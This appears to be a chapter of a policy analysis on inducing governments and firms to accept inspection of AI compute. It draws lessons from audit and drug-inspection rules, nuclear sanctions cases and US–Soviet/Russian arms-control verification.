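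### Is the law worth having?

Fried and Groswald Ozery accept that the Act produced the inspections, but they expect it to harm American investors overall. They see some value in better audits, but argue that auditors are not there to catch fraud, that managers can empty a company's accounts the day after the auditors leave, and that a fraudster in China is beyond the reach of American courts.

The harm would come if China changed its mind. Investors would sell their shares before the ban took effect, and a controlling owner could buy them out cheaply. Something similar has happened without a ban. The owners of Qihoo 360, an internet security company, bought out its American shareholders in 2016 at a valuation of $9.3 billion and relisted it in Shanghai in 2018 at over $60 billion.

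Beijing might even welcome S, the penalty for refusing inspection, because it has long wanted its best technology companies to list at home. By blocking inspectors, it could force them to return and blame Washington.

China has allowed access for four years, which is evidence against Fried and Groswald Ozery's prediction that it would renege, though they gave no date for it. Their objection that closing a market also hurts people in the country that closes it is stronger. A government facing the threat will doubt that it is real if it knows this. The case is relevant to inspection of AI compute because China let the inspectors in and kept letting them in, whether or not American shareholders gain.

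### A simpler rule for medicines

Under American drug law, a factory can also lose access to the market without any finding about its whole country. Since 2012 the law has treated a medicine as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Border officials can then stop the factory's shipments without testing them, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong with the medicine. The equivalent rule for food, from 2011, also covers refusals by a foreign government. An owner who doesn't let inspectors in within 24 hours of their request counts as refusing, unless both sides agree on another time.

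The drug rule's penalty falls immediately on one factory's goods, and usually on the party that refused inspection. Under the audit rule, by contrast, a company can be removed from a stock exchange because a secrecy law it had no part in writing blocks inspection of its auditor. The drug rule is weaker where the importing country needs the goods. The FDA has let in some medicines from factories it had banned for poor quality, because it feared shortages. It also used to give foreign factories weeks of notice before inspections, and only in May 2025 announced that it would make far more surprise visits abroad.

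### Would it work for AI compute?

Closing a market to uninspected drugs, or to the shares of uninspected firms, removes much of the danger to patients and investors there even if the firms never accept inspection. But an AI company that loses its foreign customers for refusing inspectors can still train models that may be just as dangerous. The threat of closing markets is therefore useful only if it gets the company or its government to accept inspection.

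A market ban for blocking compute inspections would have to take effect much faster than the one in the audit law. In two years, 20,000 H100-class chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than a hundred times the European threshold. Delay does little harm to an audit inspection, because the auditors' files are still there when inspectors arrive. A training run leaves records only if the host kept them, and by the time inspectors arrive the model exists. The 24-hour food rule is a better pattern for counting chips, with a few days' grace for hosts that need to arrange escorts.

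An automatic penalty also needs someone to declare that access has failed. The PCAOB could do this credibly because it had inspected auditors in dozens of countries and knew what normal access looked like. No inspectorate for AI compute has that experience, but a new one could start by adapting the PCAOB's tests. Inspectors would choose the halls and racks, the host would show complete chip records, and any technician could be required to answer questions. These tests suit a chip count, but complete files on a training run would include the weights and code, which are worth far more to a thief than an auditor's notes.

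Closing American stock exchanges to Chinese firms would put some pressure on Alibaba and Baidu, which build AI models and run data centres, but both could still trade in Hong Kong. The start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax skipped American exchanges and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and DeepSeek has no public shares. Barring Chinese models from Western customers would not do much either, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights.

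The European Union has more leverage over American companies, whose paying customers there would be hard to replace. Its AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and call for the model's withdrawal from the market. Extending that power to the data centre where a company trained the model would need new law and would conflict with American limits on inspections inside the United States. Companies can also respond by leaving the EU market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The most advanced developers could do the same if they valued the lead from uninspected training more than their European sales.

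Firms may have more influence on their government over AI than over audits in the United States, where the leading developers are rich and lobby openly, but they probably have less in China. China's securities regulator wanted the audit deal and got it past agencies that didn't. For a data centre, one of the main agencies deciding would be the Cyberspace Administration, which summoned Nvidia over the H20, and no equally powerful ministry has an obvious interest in letting foreigners in. The Chinese government also had little to lose from what auditors might uncover, since most frauds were private. A limit on training would require it to give up something it wants, which makes G, the value of the forbidden activity, much larger.

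Discretion is the easiest of these conditions to copy, at least partly. Inspectors could review chip registers, purchase records and power bills in a reading room in Hong Kong or Singapore, with host officials present, and each government could describe the visit in its own words. They could also ask for particular chips to be brought there. But to find undeclared racks, inspectors would eventually have to walk through the data center. In the audit case, American inspectors were working in Shanghai by the fourth year.

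## Sanctions on governments that refuse inspectors

Sanctions put pressure on a government directly, whereas Congress's stock-exchange threat targeted Chinese companies and left Beijing to decide how much their losses mattered. One or more states cut a country off from trade, finance, aid or weapons until its government does what they want, which in nuclear disputes has usually included opening sites to inspectors. In the acceptance condition, sanctions are part of S, the penalty for refusing, and they can do far more damage than a trade blacklisting. Sanctions have a poor reputation because Iraq, Iran and North Korea all misled inspectors or kept them out despite years of heavy sanctions.

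### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have a reputation for failing because people look only at the failures. In 1976 the US Congress passed a law cutting off economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium-enrichment equipment, unless the buyer let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear plants. More laws followed over the next two years. Leaders who wanted a bomb but relied on American money or protection could then see that they risked losing that support, and most of them never started a weapons program. The leaders who did start one had little to lose, and the United States ended up sanctioning them.

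Nicholas Miller of Brown University studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already running, but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one. He counts nearly a dozen countries that began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple since.

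Counting only imposed sanctions can greatly understate how well a sanctions policy works. In an invented example, twenty governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea once sanctions become likely. The other five start programmes and come under sanctions, and one of them later stops. The imposed sanctions succeed in one case out of five, but the policy prevents or ends sixteen programmes out of twenty.

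Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in those decades, and states that depend on the United States often have its protection too, so they need a bomb less. South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because both governments felt seriously threatened and had already begun work on a bomb. In the mid-1970s Washington told South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put the whole alliance at risk, and Seoul cancelled the purchase. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), concludes that a threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

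Sanctions also depend on the sanctioning state staying committed to them. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. Within two years it had offered Pakistan a large new aid package. It cut the aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan's leaders could reasonably conclude that the chance of a penalty depended on events unrelated to their nuclear programme.

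Miller measured whether states began weapons programmes, not whether they admitted inspectors, but the two are linked because the 1976 law made accepting inspection the way to avoid the penalty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) adds that a civil nuclear industry makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and makes sanctions more expensive for the sanctioned country. A country whose economy relies on imported AI chips and foreign cloud customers would be exposed in the same way.

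### When a sanction is already in force

Threats also have an advantage that doesn't depend on which states end up under sanctions. The term sS in the acceptance condition assumes that a state escapes the penalty if it admits inspectors. A state already under sanctions may doubt that. If s′ is the chance that sanctions continue even after it admits inspectors, the pressure on it is

(s − s′) × S

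Suppose the sanctions cost a government 100 units, and it thinks they have a 0.9 chance of continuing if it refuses inspectors. If admitting inspectors would certainly end the sanctions, the pressure to do so is 90. If the government thinks the sanctions have a 0.8 chance of continuing even if it admits inspectors, the pressure is only 10. Doubling the severity of the sanctions would raise the pressure to 20. Halving the chance that they continue after inspectors are admitted, from 0.8 to 0.4, would raise it to 50.

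When sanctions are only threatened, s′ is usually close to zero, because nobody has to do anything to spare a state that cooperates. Once sanctions are imposed, somebody has to act to lift them, often a parliament or council in which the state's enemies have votes. Meanwhile, the state finds smugglers and new trading partners, which makes S smaller every year.

### Iraq

After Iraq was driven out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations Security Council kept a near-total trade ban on the country and demanded that it give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under inspection. The ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done this, so any of the five permanent members could veto lifting it.

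By 1998, inspectors working under the sanctions on Iraq had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, and the next year inspectors had the main factory demolished. Iraq obstructed much of this work, but it made concessions when it thought sanctions relief was near. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, it accepted permanent monitoring of its industry in the hope of selling oil again.

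American leaders repeatedly indicated that they would not lift the sanctions on Iraq. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that they should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November President Clinton said they would last as long as Saddam did, and in 1998 Congress made his removal American policy. Saddam had to assume that Iraq would face nearly the same sanctions whether or not it complied. Iraq ended its cooperation in October 1998, and the inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

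These statements can't fully explain Iraq's failure to cooperate, since Iraq denied having biological weapons in its first declaration, in April 1991, a month before Bush spoke. Saddam also wanted Iran to keep fearing his weapons. The sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis far more than the people who decided whether to admit inspectors, and government control of food rations may have strengthened the regime. But France and Russia were by then arguing for relief, and a clear American promise of it would have given Iraqi officials who favoured cooperation a stronger argument.

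Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. Iraq let them into the palaces it had once closed, so the threat of invasion had won access that a decade of sanctions had not. The inspectors made more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded in March 2003 and overthrew the government.

### Libya

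Muammar Gaddafi's Libya was under two sets of sanctions, one from the United Nations and one from the United States. The UN imposed its sanctions because of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It suspended them in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects for trial, and ended them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families. Gaddafi could see from this that concessions brought relief. The American sanctions, which were older and wider, still kept American oil companies and their equipment out of the country.

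Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. In December Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors confirm it. Libya had far less to lose than its purchases suggested, because much of the nuclear equipment was still in crates.

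Libya then gave access in stages and the United States eased sanctions in stages, so neither side had to trust the other with more than one step at a time. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear documents and parts, and in February the United States lifted its ban on travel to Libya. It ended most trade restrictions in April, after more material had left and Libya had signed the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. It released frozen assets in September and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

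It is hard to tell what influenced Gaddafi most. The talks began just as the United States invaded Iraq, and the seizure of the ship showed him that the programme was no longer secret. But American negotiators have said that Libya was already offering to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when Washington wanted to settle Lockerbie first. That suggests the wish to end sanctions came before the fear of invasion. The inspections also missed some chemical shells that Gaddafi had never declared, which the new government found after he fell.

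In 2011 Gaddafi used the army against an uprising, NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said that disarming Libya was a way to prepare to invade it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson in public. NATO intervened because of the uprising, not the weapons deal. But a ruler deciding whether to open his weapons sites will consider whether he will be safer afterwards, and a promise to lift sanctions addresses only one of his fears.

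### Iran

Iran comes closest to a comparison over time, because the same country had a believable promise of sanctions relief, then lost the relief, and later came under attack.

Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks cut its oil exports by about half after 2012. The sanctions, a new Iranian president and an American concession that Iran could keep some enrichment led to a deal in July 2015. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors watch its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If Iran disputed a request to visit a suspicious site, the deal required it to settle the matter or open the site within 24 days. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the steps the deal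 required.

Even then the relief disappointed Iran. Many foreign banks stayed away because American sanctions over terrorism and human rights were still in force and the fines for breaking them were large. Miller (2019) suggests that governments that impose sanctions should make relief prompt and meaningful by guaranteeing export deals and stating clearly which business is legal, and that they may also have to lift some non-nuclear sanctions.

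On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and restored US sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. US sanctions relief had depended on waivers that a president had to keep renewing, and Congress had never voted to approve the deal. According to a review of Miller's later book by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the withdrawal showed how tempting it is to drop a commitment made by a president of the other party.

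Inspectors kept their access for almost three more years. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, but it stopped applying the Additional Protocol only in February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist. The law gave other governments two months to lift sanctions. Iran kept the IAEA's cameras running at first but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras after the agency's board criticised it. Losing sanctions relief therefore didn't end inspection at once, but it removed Iran's reason to accept the most intrusive part, and inspectors lost more access with each later dispute.

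### The return of UN sanctions

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept Russia and China from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in late September.

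By then American sanctions had already scared away most of Iran's customers, and China, which bought most of its oil, rejected the UN measures as invalid. The mechanism made the penalty certain but added little to the sanctions Iran already faced. The six restored resolutions also require Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment, but the IAEA has been unable to check whether it has, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

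### Inspectors after the air strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in later that month. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, saying the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution* (2026).

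Inspectors regained some access through diplomacy that autumn. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed new procedures in Cairo, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that month after another vote by the IAEA's board criticising Iran.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. In June an interim peace accord opened 60 days of talks, and Grossi announced that inspections would resume. Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that the bombed sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement and "practical steps" to lift American sanctions, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran had reason to want the relief first, because the United States had left the earlier nuclear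 deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

The IAEA board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the Security Council since June 2025 to give it a chance to cooperate. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, said the delays had brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Later that month, Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

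Inspectors got into the Bushehr power station a few days after the vote. Grossi told the board in November that it was the only place they inspected that quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran gives up very little by opening Bushehr, since the reactor runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and nobody has bombed it. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant*). It also can't account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which inspectors should normally check every month.

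Iran's reasons for refusing have changed. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also reports that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said the agency must keep what it learned confidential. Iran may be using these complaints as a pretext to hide its uranium, but it also has reason to fear that inspectors' findings would leak and confirm where to strike. Air strikes are meant to raise S, the penalty for refusing, but they also raise C, the harm a state expects from granting access, and for Iran C may have risen more.

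If a state threatened to bomb undeclared AI data centres, every host government that feared an attack would have a reason to keep the locations of its data centres secret, even if they were not being used for forbidden training.

### Making relief believable

In all three countries, the promise of relief mattered as much as the severity of the sanctions. Most of the ways to strengthen that promise concern who has to act for relief to arrive and to last.

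One option is to give sanctions an expiry date. The UN sanctions on Iraq had none, so a single veto could keep them in place indefinitely. Since 2000 the Security Council has often set time limits on new sanctions, which end unless members vote to renew them. A sanctioned state then needs the support of only one permanent member to get relief, instead of all five. But that member can also veto renewal for a state that has admitted no inspectors, so expiry dates suit sanctions for small breaches better than sanctions for a secret weapon.

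Libya's deal worked through small steps, each rewarded before the next. A government withholding AI chips could do the same, perhaps releasing a tenth of a blocked order after the first random count and the rest as the counts continued. If that government later broke the agreement, the host would keep the chips it had already received, whereas Iran lost its oil sales when US sanctions returned.

Relief is also more believable when the sanctions have a single purpose. The sanctions on Iraq became a tool for removing Saddam Hussein, and the American sanctions on Iran covered terrorism and human rights as well as uranium. A legislature can make relief more believable by voting for it, since a later president would then need another vote, or at least a public fight, to reverse it. But few legislatures like to vote for lifting sanctions on an enemy, which is the kind of government that most needs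 this guarantee.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that will accept neither inspection nor sanctions can leave the agreement that requires inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets members withdraw on three months' notice.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites in 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In a deal with the United States the next year, it froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. In late 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced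 its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the missile and nuclear tests, but never for the withdrawal itself.

Iranian lawmakers have been discussing the same course. In September 2026 they pushed to speed up a bill to leave the treaty, and many argued that membership would "bring nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The argument has some logic, because the treaty was supposed to give Iran access to peaceful nuclear technology and protection from suspicion, and Iran has had little of either. If sanctions and air strikes come anyway, s′ is as high inside the treaty as s is outside it.

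The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set binding limits on the greenhouse gases of industrial countries. Crossen notes that governments wanted a credible compliance system once the limits became binding. The enforcement school would predict this for an agreement that demands more of its members. Governments created a committee with two branches, one to advise countries in difficulty and one to penalise countries that broke the rules. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, so a country 100 million tonnes over would have to make up 130 million. It would also have to submit a plan for meeting its limit and would lose its right to sell emission permits to other countries.

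The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch did well at enforcing the duty to count emissions properly, the part of the treaty closest to inspection. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from the permit market because Greece lacked a reliable system for measuring its emissions. Greece repaired the system and regained access in November. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine went through similar suspensions. The branch acted quickly, the remedy was clear and cheap, and countries regained access within months of the repair.

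Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990, on average, from 2008 to 2012. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying that buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could judge Canada's total and apply the protocol's 30 per cent penalty for exceeding the target.

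The penalty was probably not the main reason Canada left Kyoto. The governing Conservatives had opposed the treaty for years, and the permits themselves were a larger cost. Japan and Russia had also refused to take on limits for the next period, so a penalty deducted from future allowances meant little to a country that could decline to have any. But Canada's exit shows why a penalty that falls only on members can't hold a state that finds the rule expensive. Before Canada left, Crossen had argued that deeper environmental treaties need stronger enforcement that members also see as legitimate. Members had consented to Kyoto's penalties, but could escape them by leaving.

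The ozone treaty's trade ban applied to countries outside the treaty, which made leaving worse than staying. An agreement on AI compute could do the same if its members refused chips, repairs and cloud contracts to any state that left, and if it set a notice period for withdrawal longer than the months a large training run takes. Members could also require a departing state either to keep the chips they had supplied under inspection or to return them.

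### Who could sanction the United States or China?

By Miller's reasoning, threats of sanctions over AI compute should work best on countries that depend on the state making the threat. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and others rely on American chips, and some also rely on American protection. If Washington clearly stated what inspection it required and what would follow a refusal, it might never have to carry out the threat. Its November 2026 rule on five countries names the penalties but not how to avoid them, so those countries cannot judge how likely they are to be penalized even if they cooperate.

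The United States and China hold most of the advanced AI chips, and neither depends on another country the way South Korea depended on Washington in 1975. Both can veto sanctions in the Security Council. A mechanism like the one in the Iran deal could get around the vetoes, but only if both governments had first agreed to suspended sanctions on themselves, and nothing suggests they would. Sanctions would also require other countries to stop trading with one of the world's two largest economies. Iran's oil sales to China show how much one large trading partner can weaken sanctions, even on a middle-sized country.

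The countries that make AI chips depend more on the United States than it does on them, and this is the kind of dependence that Miller found decisive. American AI companies do need Taiwanese factories, Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. If those three governments together demanded inspections in return for chips, the companies could not replace these suppliers for years. But Washington could retaliate against all three at once, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence and the Dutch company ASML uses light sources made in San Diego.

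China has shown that it can hurt the United States without help from other countries. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and weapons. In the truce that followed, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. That bargain covered trade measures that each side could reverse in a day. Access to American data centres would be a much larger demand, and Beijing would have to expect the same demand in return.

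The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, a sanction it has not offered to lift in return for inspection. In the terms used for Iraq, s and s′ are equal, so however much the controls hurt China, they give it no reason to open a data centre to inspectors, though they have given it a reason to make its own chips. Washington could give China a reason to accept inspection by offering to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies that accepted inspection of all their compute. Many in Congress would see that as arming a rival, and Chinese officials who remember the repeated changes in the rules on the H20 and H200 would not count on the sales continuing.

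A new threat would face a similar problem. It would work only if China believed that the United States would hold back if China complied. The United States has tightened its controls several times in four years for reasons unrelated to inspection, so China may expect further restrictions whatever it does.

An international agency would have no more power to compel governments that refuse inspectors. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to achieve soon, because a central body would need the power to demand it. A public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements is much more feasible because nobody has to consent to it, but it can't show what a chip is computing.

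The strongest threats against American and Chinese AI companies would come from their own governments. Krawec suggests that American companies might publish more about their models to avoid new legislation, and the same fear could persuade them to accept chip counts before a law requires it. China's government can order a company to admit inspectors. Neither government would make its companies admit foreign inspectors without getting something from the other.

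## Inspection between the strongest states

If Washington and Beijing will not admit foreign inspectors without getting something in return, each would most naturally ask to send its own inspectors to the other country on the same terms. Arms control specialists call this reciprocity.

Reciprocity matters most between powerful states because other inducements work badly between them. A country that is building its own chip industry won't open its best laboratories in return for a shipment of better chips, and its rival doesn't want to strengthen it. Penalties provoke retaliation, such as China's rare earth restrictions in 2025. In the acceptance condition, the reward and penalty terms, qR and sS, therefore shrink towards zero. Acceptance then depends mainly on whether M, the value of seeing the other side inspected, outweighs C + G, the burden of access plus the value of the forbidden activity.

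A government gets M only while the other side admits inspectors. Suppose each government puts M at 50 and C + G at 30. If each is sure the other will admit inspectors, both accept. If one expects a refusal, its own M falls to zero and it refuses too. Let p be the chance that the other side admits inspectors and keeps admitting them. A government then accepts only if p × 50 > 30, so p must exceed 0.6. A smaller first step, such as only counting chips, would require less trust. With M at 20 and C + G at 5, p would have to exceed only 0.25.

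The same sum shows why a country that is well ahead may resist inspection. It has more secrets to lose and less to learn than its rival, so its C is higher and its M is lower.

Reciprocity also has a built-in penalty. A government whose inspectors are locked out can lock out the other side's inspectors the next day, without a Security Council vote or harm to its own exporters. But this penalty has little effect on a state that has just finished a forbidden training run, because it already has what it wanted and can go without inspecting its rival's data centres for a while.

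### Thirty Americans in Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work.

Showing that nobody was making new missiles was harder. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, the main banned missile, and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked much like part of the SS-20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for thirteen years and checked what left through the gate. They could measure, weigh and X-ray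 any load big enough to be a banned missile, and have a few missile canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, the American missile that Moscow most wanted eliminated.

The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to other declared sites. Each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that, or 185 in all. Some of the missiles were based in allied countries, so West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit Americans. An American–Chinese agreement on AI compute would need similar consent from countries such as Malaysia, where companies from both sides use data centres.

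The inspectors stayed outside the assembly halls, which kept C low. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the American X-ray scanner would work and shipped several missiles unscanned. The two governments agreed on procedures within weeks, and the post kept operating.

Unlike occasional visits, a permanent inspection post at the gate of a data centre would catch an operator who moved chips out, or brought undeclared ones in, after the inspectors had finished counting. Inspectors at the gate would not learn what the chips were computing, because a finished model can leave the building over a cable.

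### What changed in Moscow

For most of the Cold War Soviet leaders treated inspection on their own soil as licensed spying. Several things had changed by 1987.

In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes. The Soviet SS-20s could not reach the United States. Moscow therefore had a strong reason to want the American missiles removed and to verify their removal for itself.

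Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, his government agreed to let other states inspect military exercises on Soviet territory and gave up the right to refuse. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States limit its space-based missile defence programme before any deal on intermediate-range missiles. That May a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister and many senior officers. He already distrusted the generals' objections to inspection, and after that they were less able to resist it.

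The Pershing missiles alone did not get Moscow to accept inspection. They had been in Germany for more than a year before Gorbachev took over, and Moscow had not changed its position in that time. But a reforming leader might not have used his authority to push for the treaty either if he had nothing to gain from it.

The missiles covered by the treaty were also a good place to start, because both countries kept their long-range weapons and a mistake would not have left either defenceless. Baker notes that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker also finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty and its two successors with on-site inspection. However, the INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, and the United States later accused Russia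 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

Equal terms can also become unequal in practice. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant under a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons until the treaty expired in December 2009. Russia refused to renew the post, partly because the Americans were learning much more than the Russians were. Russia was still building new missiles there, while the United States was building none. Under compute inspections, the country building more data centres would have the same complaint.

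### Counting warheads under New START

The next treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and let each make up to 18 inspections a year. On a typical visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The host removed its nose and showed them the warheads under covers that hid their design, and the inspectors counted them and compared the total with the number the host had declared.

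The United States and Russia carried out over 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in ten years, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over the nine years before inspections stopped. Both governments used almost all of these, which suggests that they valued the inspections highly.

The two countries agreed to stop the visits in 2020 because of Covid. According to the American research group NTI, the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. Russia complained that Western sanctions had closed airspace to its aircraft and made visas hard to get, so only the Americans could have made their visits. This argument from reciprocity was perhaps partly an excuse, since Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and the United States was arming Ukraine.

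On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later Russia formally told Washington that the suspension covered both inspections and the exchange of data on stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Putin also said it was absurd for the West to ask to inspect Russian bomber bases that he believed it was helping Ukraine attack with drones. Iran made much the same argument in 2026, and it is hard to answer during a war.

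The United States responded in kind in June 2023 by withholding notifications about its missiles and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Russia did not change its mind. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but the State Department reported that it could not verify that Russia did so in 2024, and that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit for part of the year.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep observing New START's central limits after the treaty ended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. American officials wanted a new treaty that included China. In late 2020 the first Trump administration had offered to extend New START briefly if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused,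 according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists.

If the only penalty for refusing inspection is losing the right to inspect the other side, it cannot deter a party that no longer values that right. Russia was willing to give up inspecting American bases because the war in Ukraine mattered more. An agreement on AI compute would face the same problem over Taiwan. China and the United States last met specifically on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China broke off the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

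China has never accepted inspection of its nuclear weapons. It has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing them, on the ground that Washington and Moscow each have far more warheads than it does (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In November 2026 Trump told Fox News that the Chinese respond to his requests by asking whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. Beijing could similarly argue that the country with more AI chips should open its data centres first, or reduce its stock before anyone's chips are counted.

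### Why two states send their own inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, which contain 99 verification mechanisms. In bilateral treaties, the parties' own inspectors carried out the verification in 95 per cent of cases. Inspectors from an institution did so in 4.9 per cent of bilateral cases and in 47.4 per cent of cases in treaties with many members. The percentages evidently count mechanisms rather than treaties, because no number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9 per cent. A treaty with many mechanisms therefore counts for more than one with few. Most of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent largely describes how those two dealt with each other.

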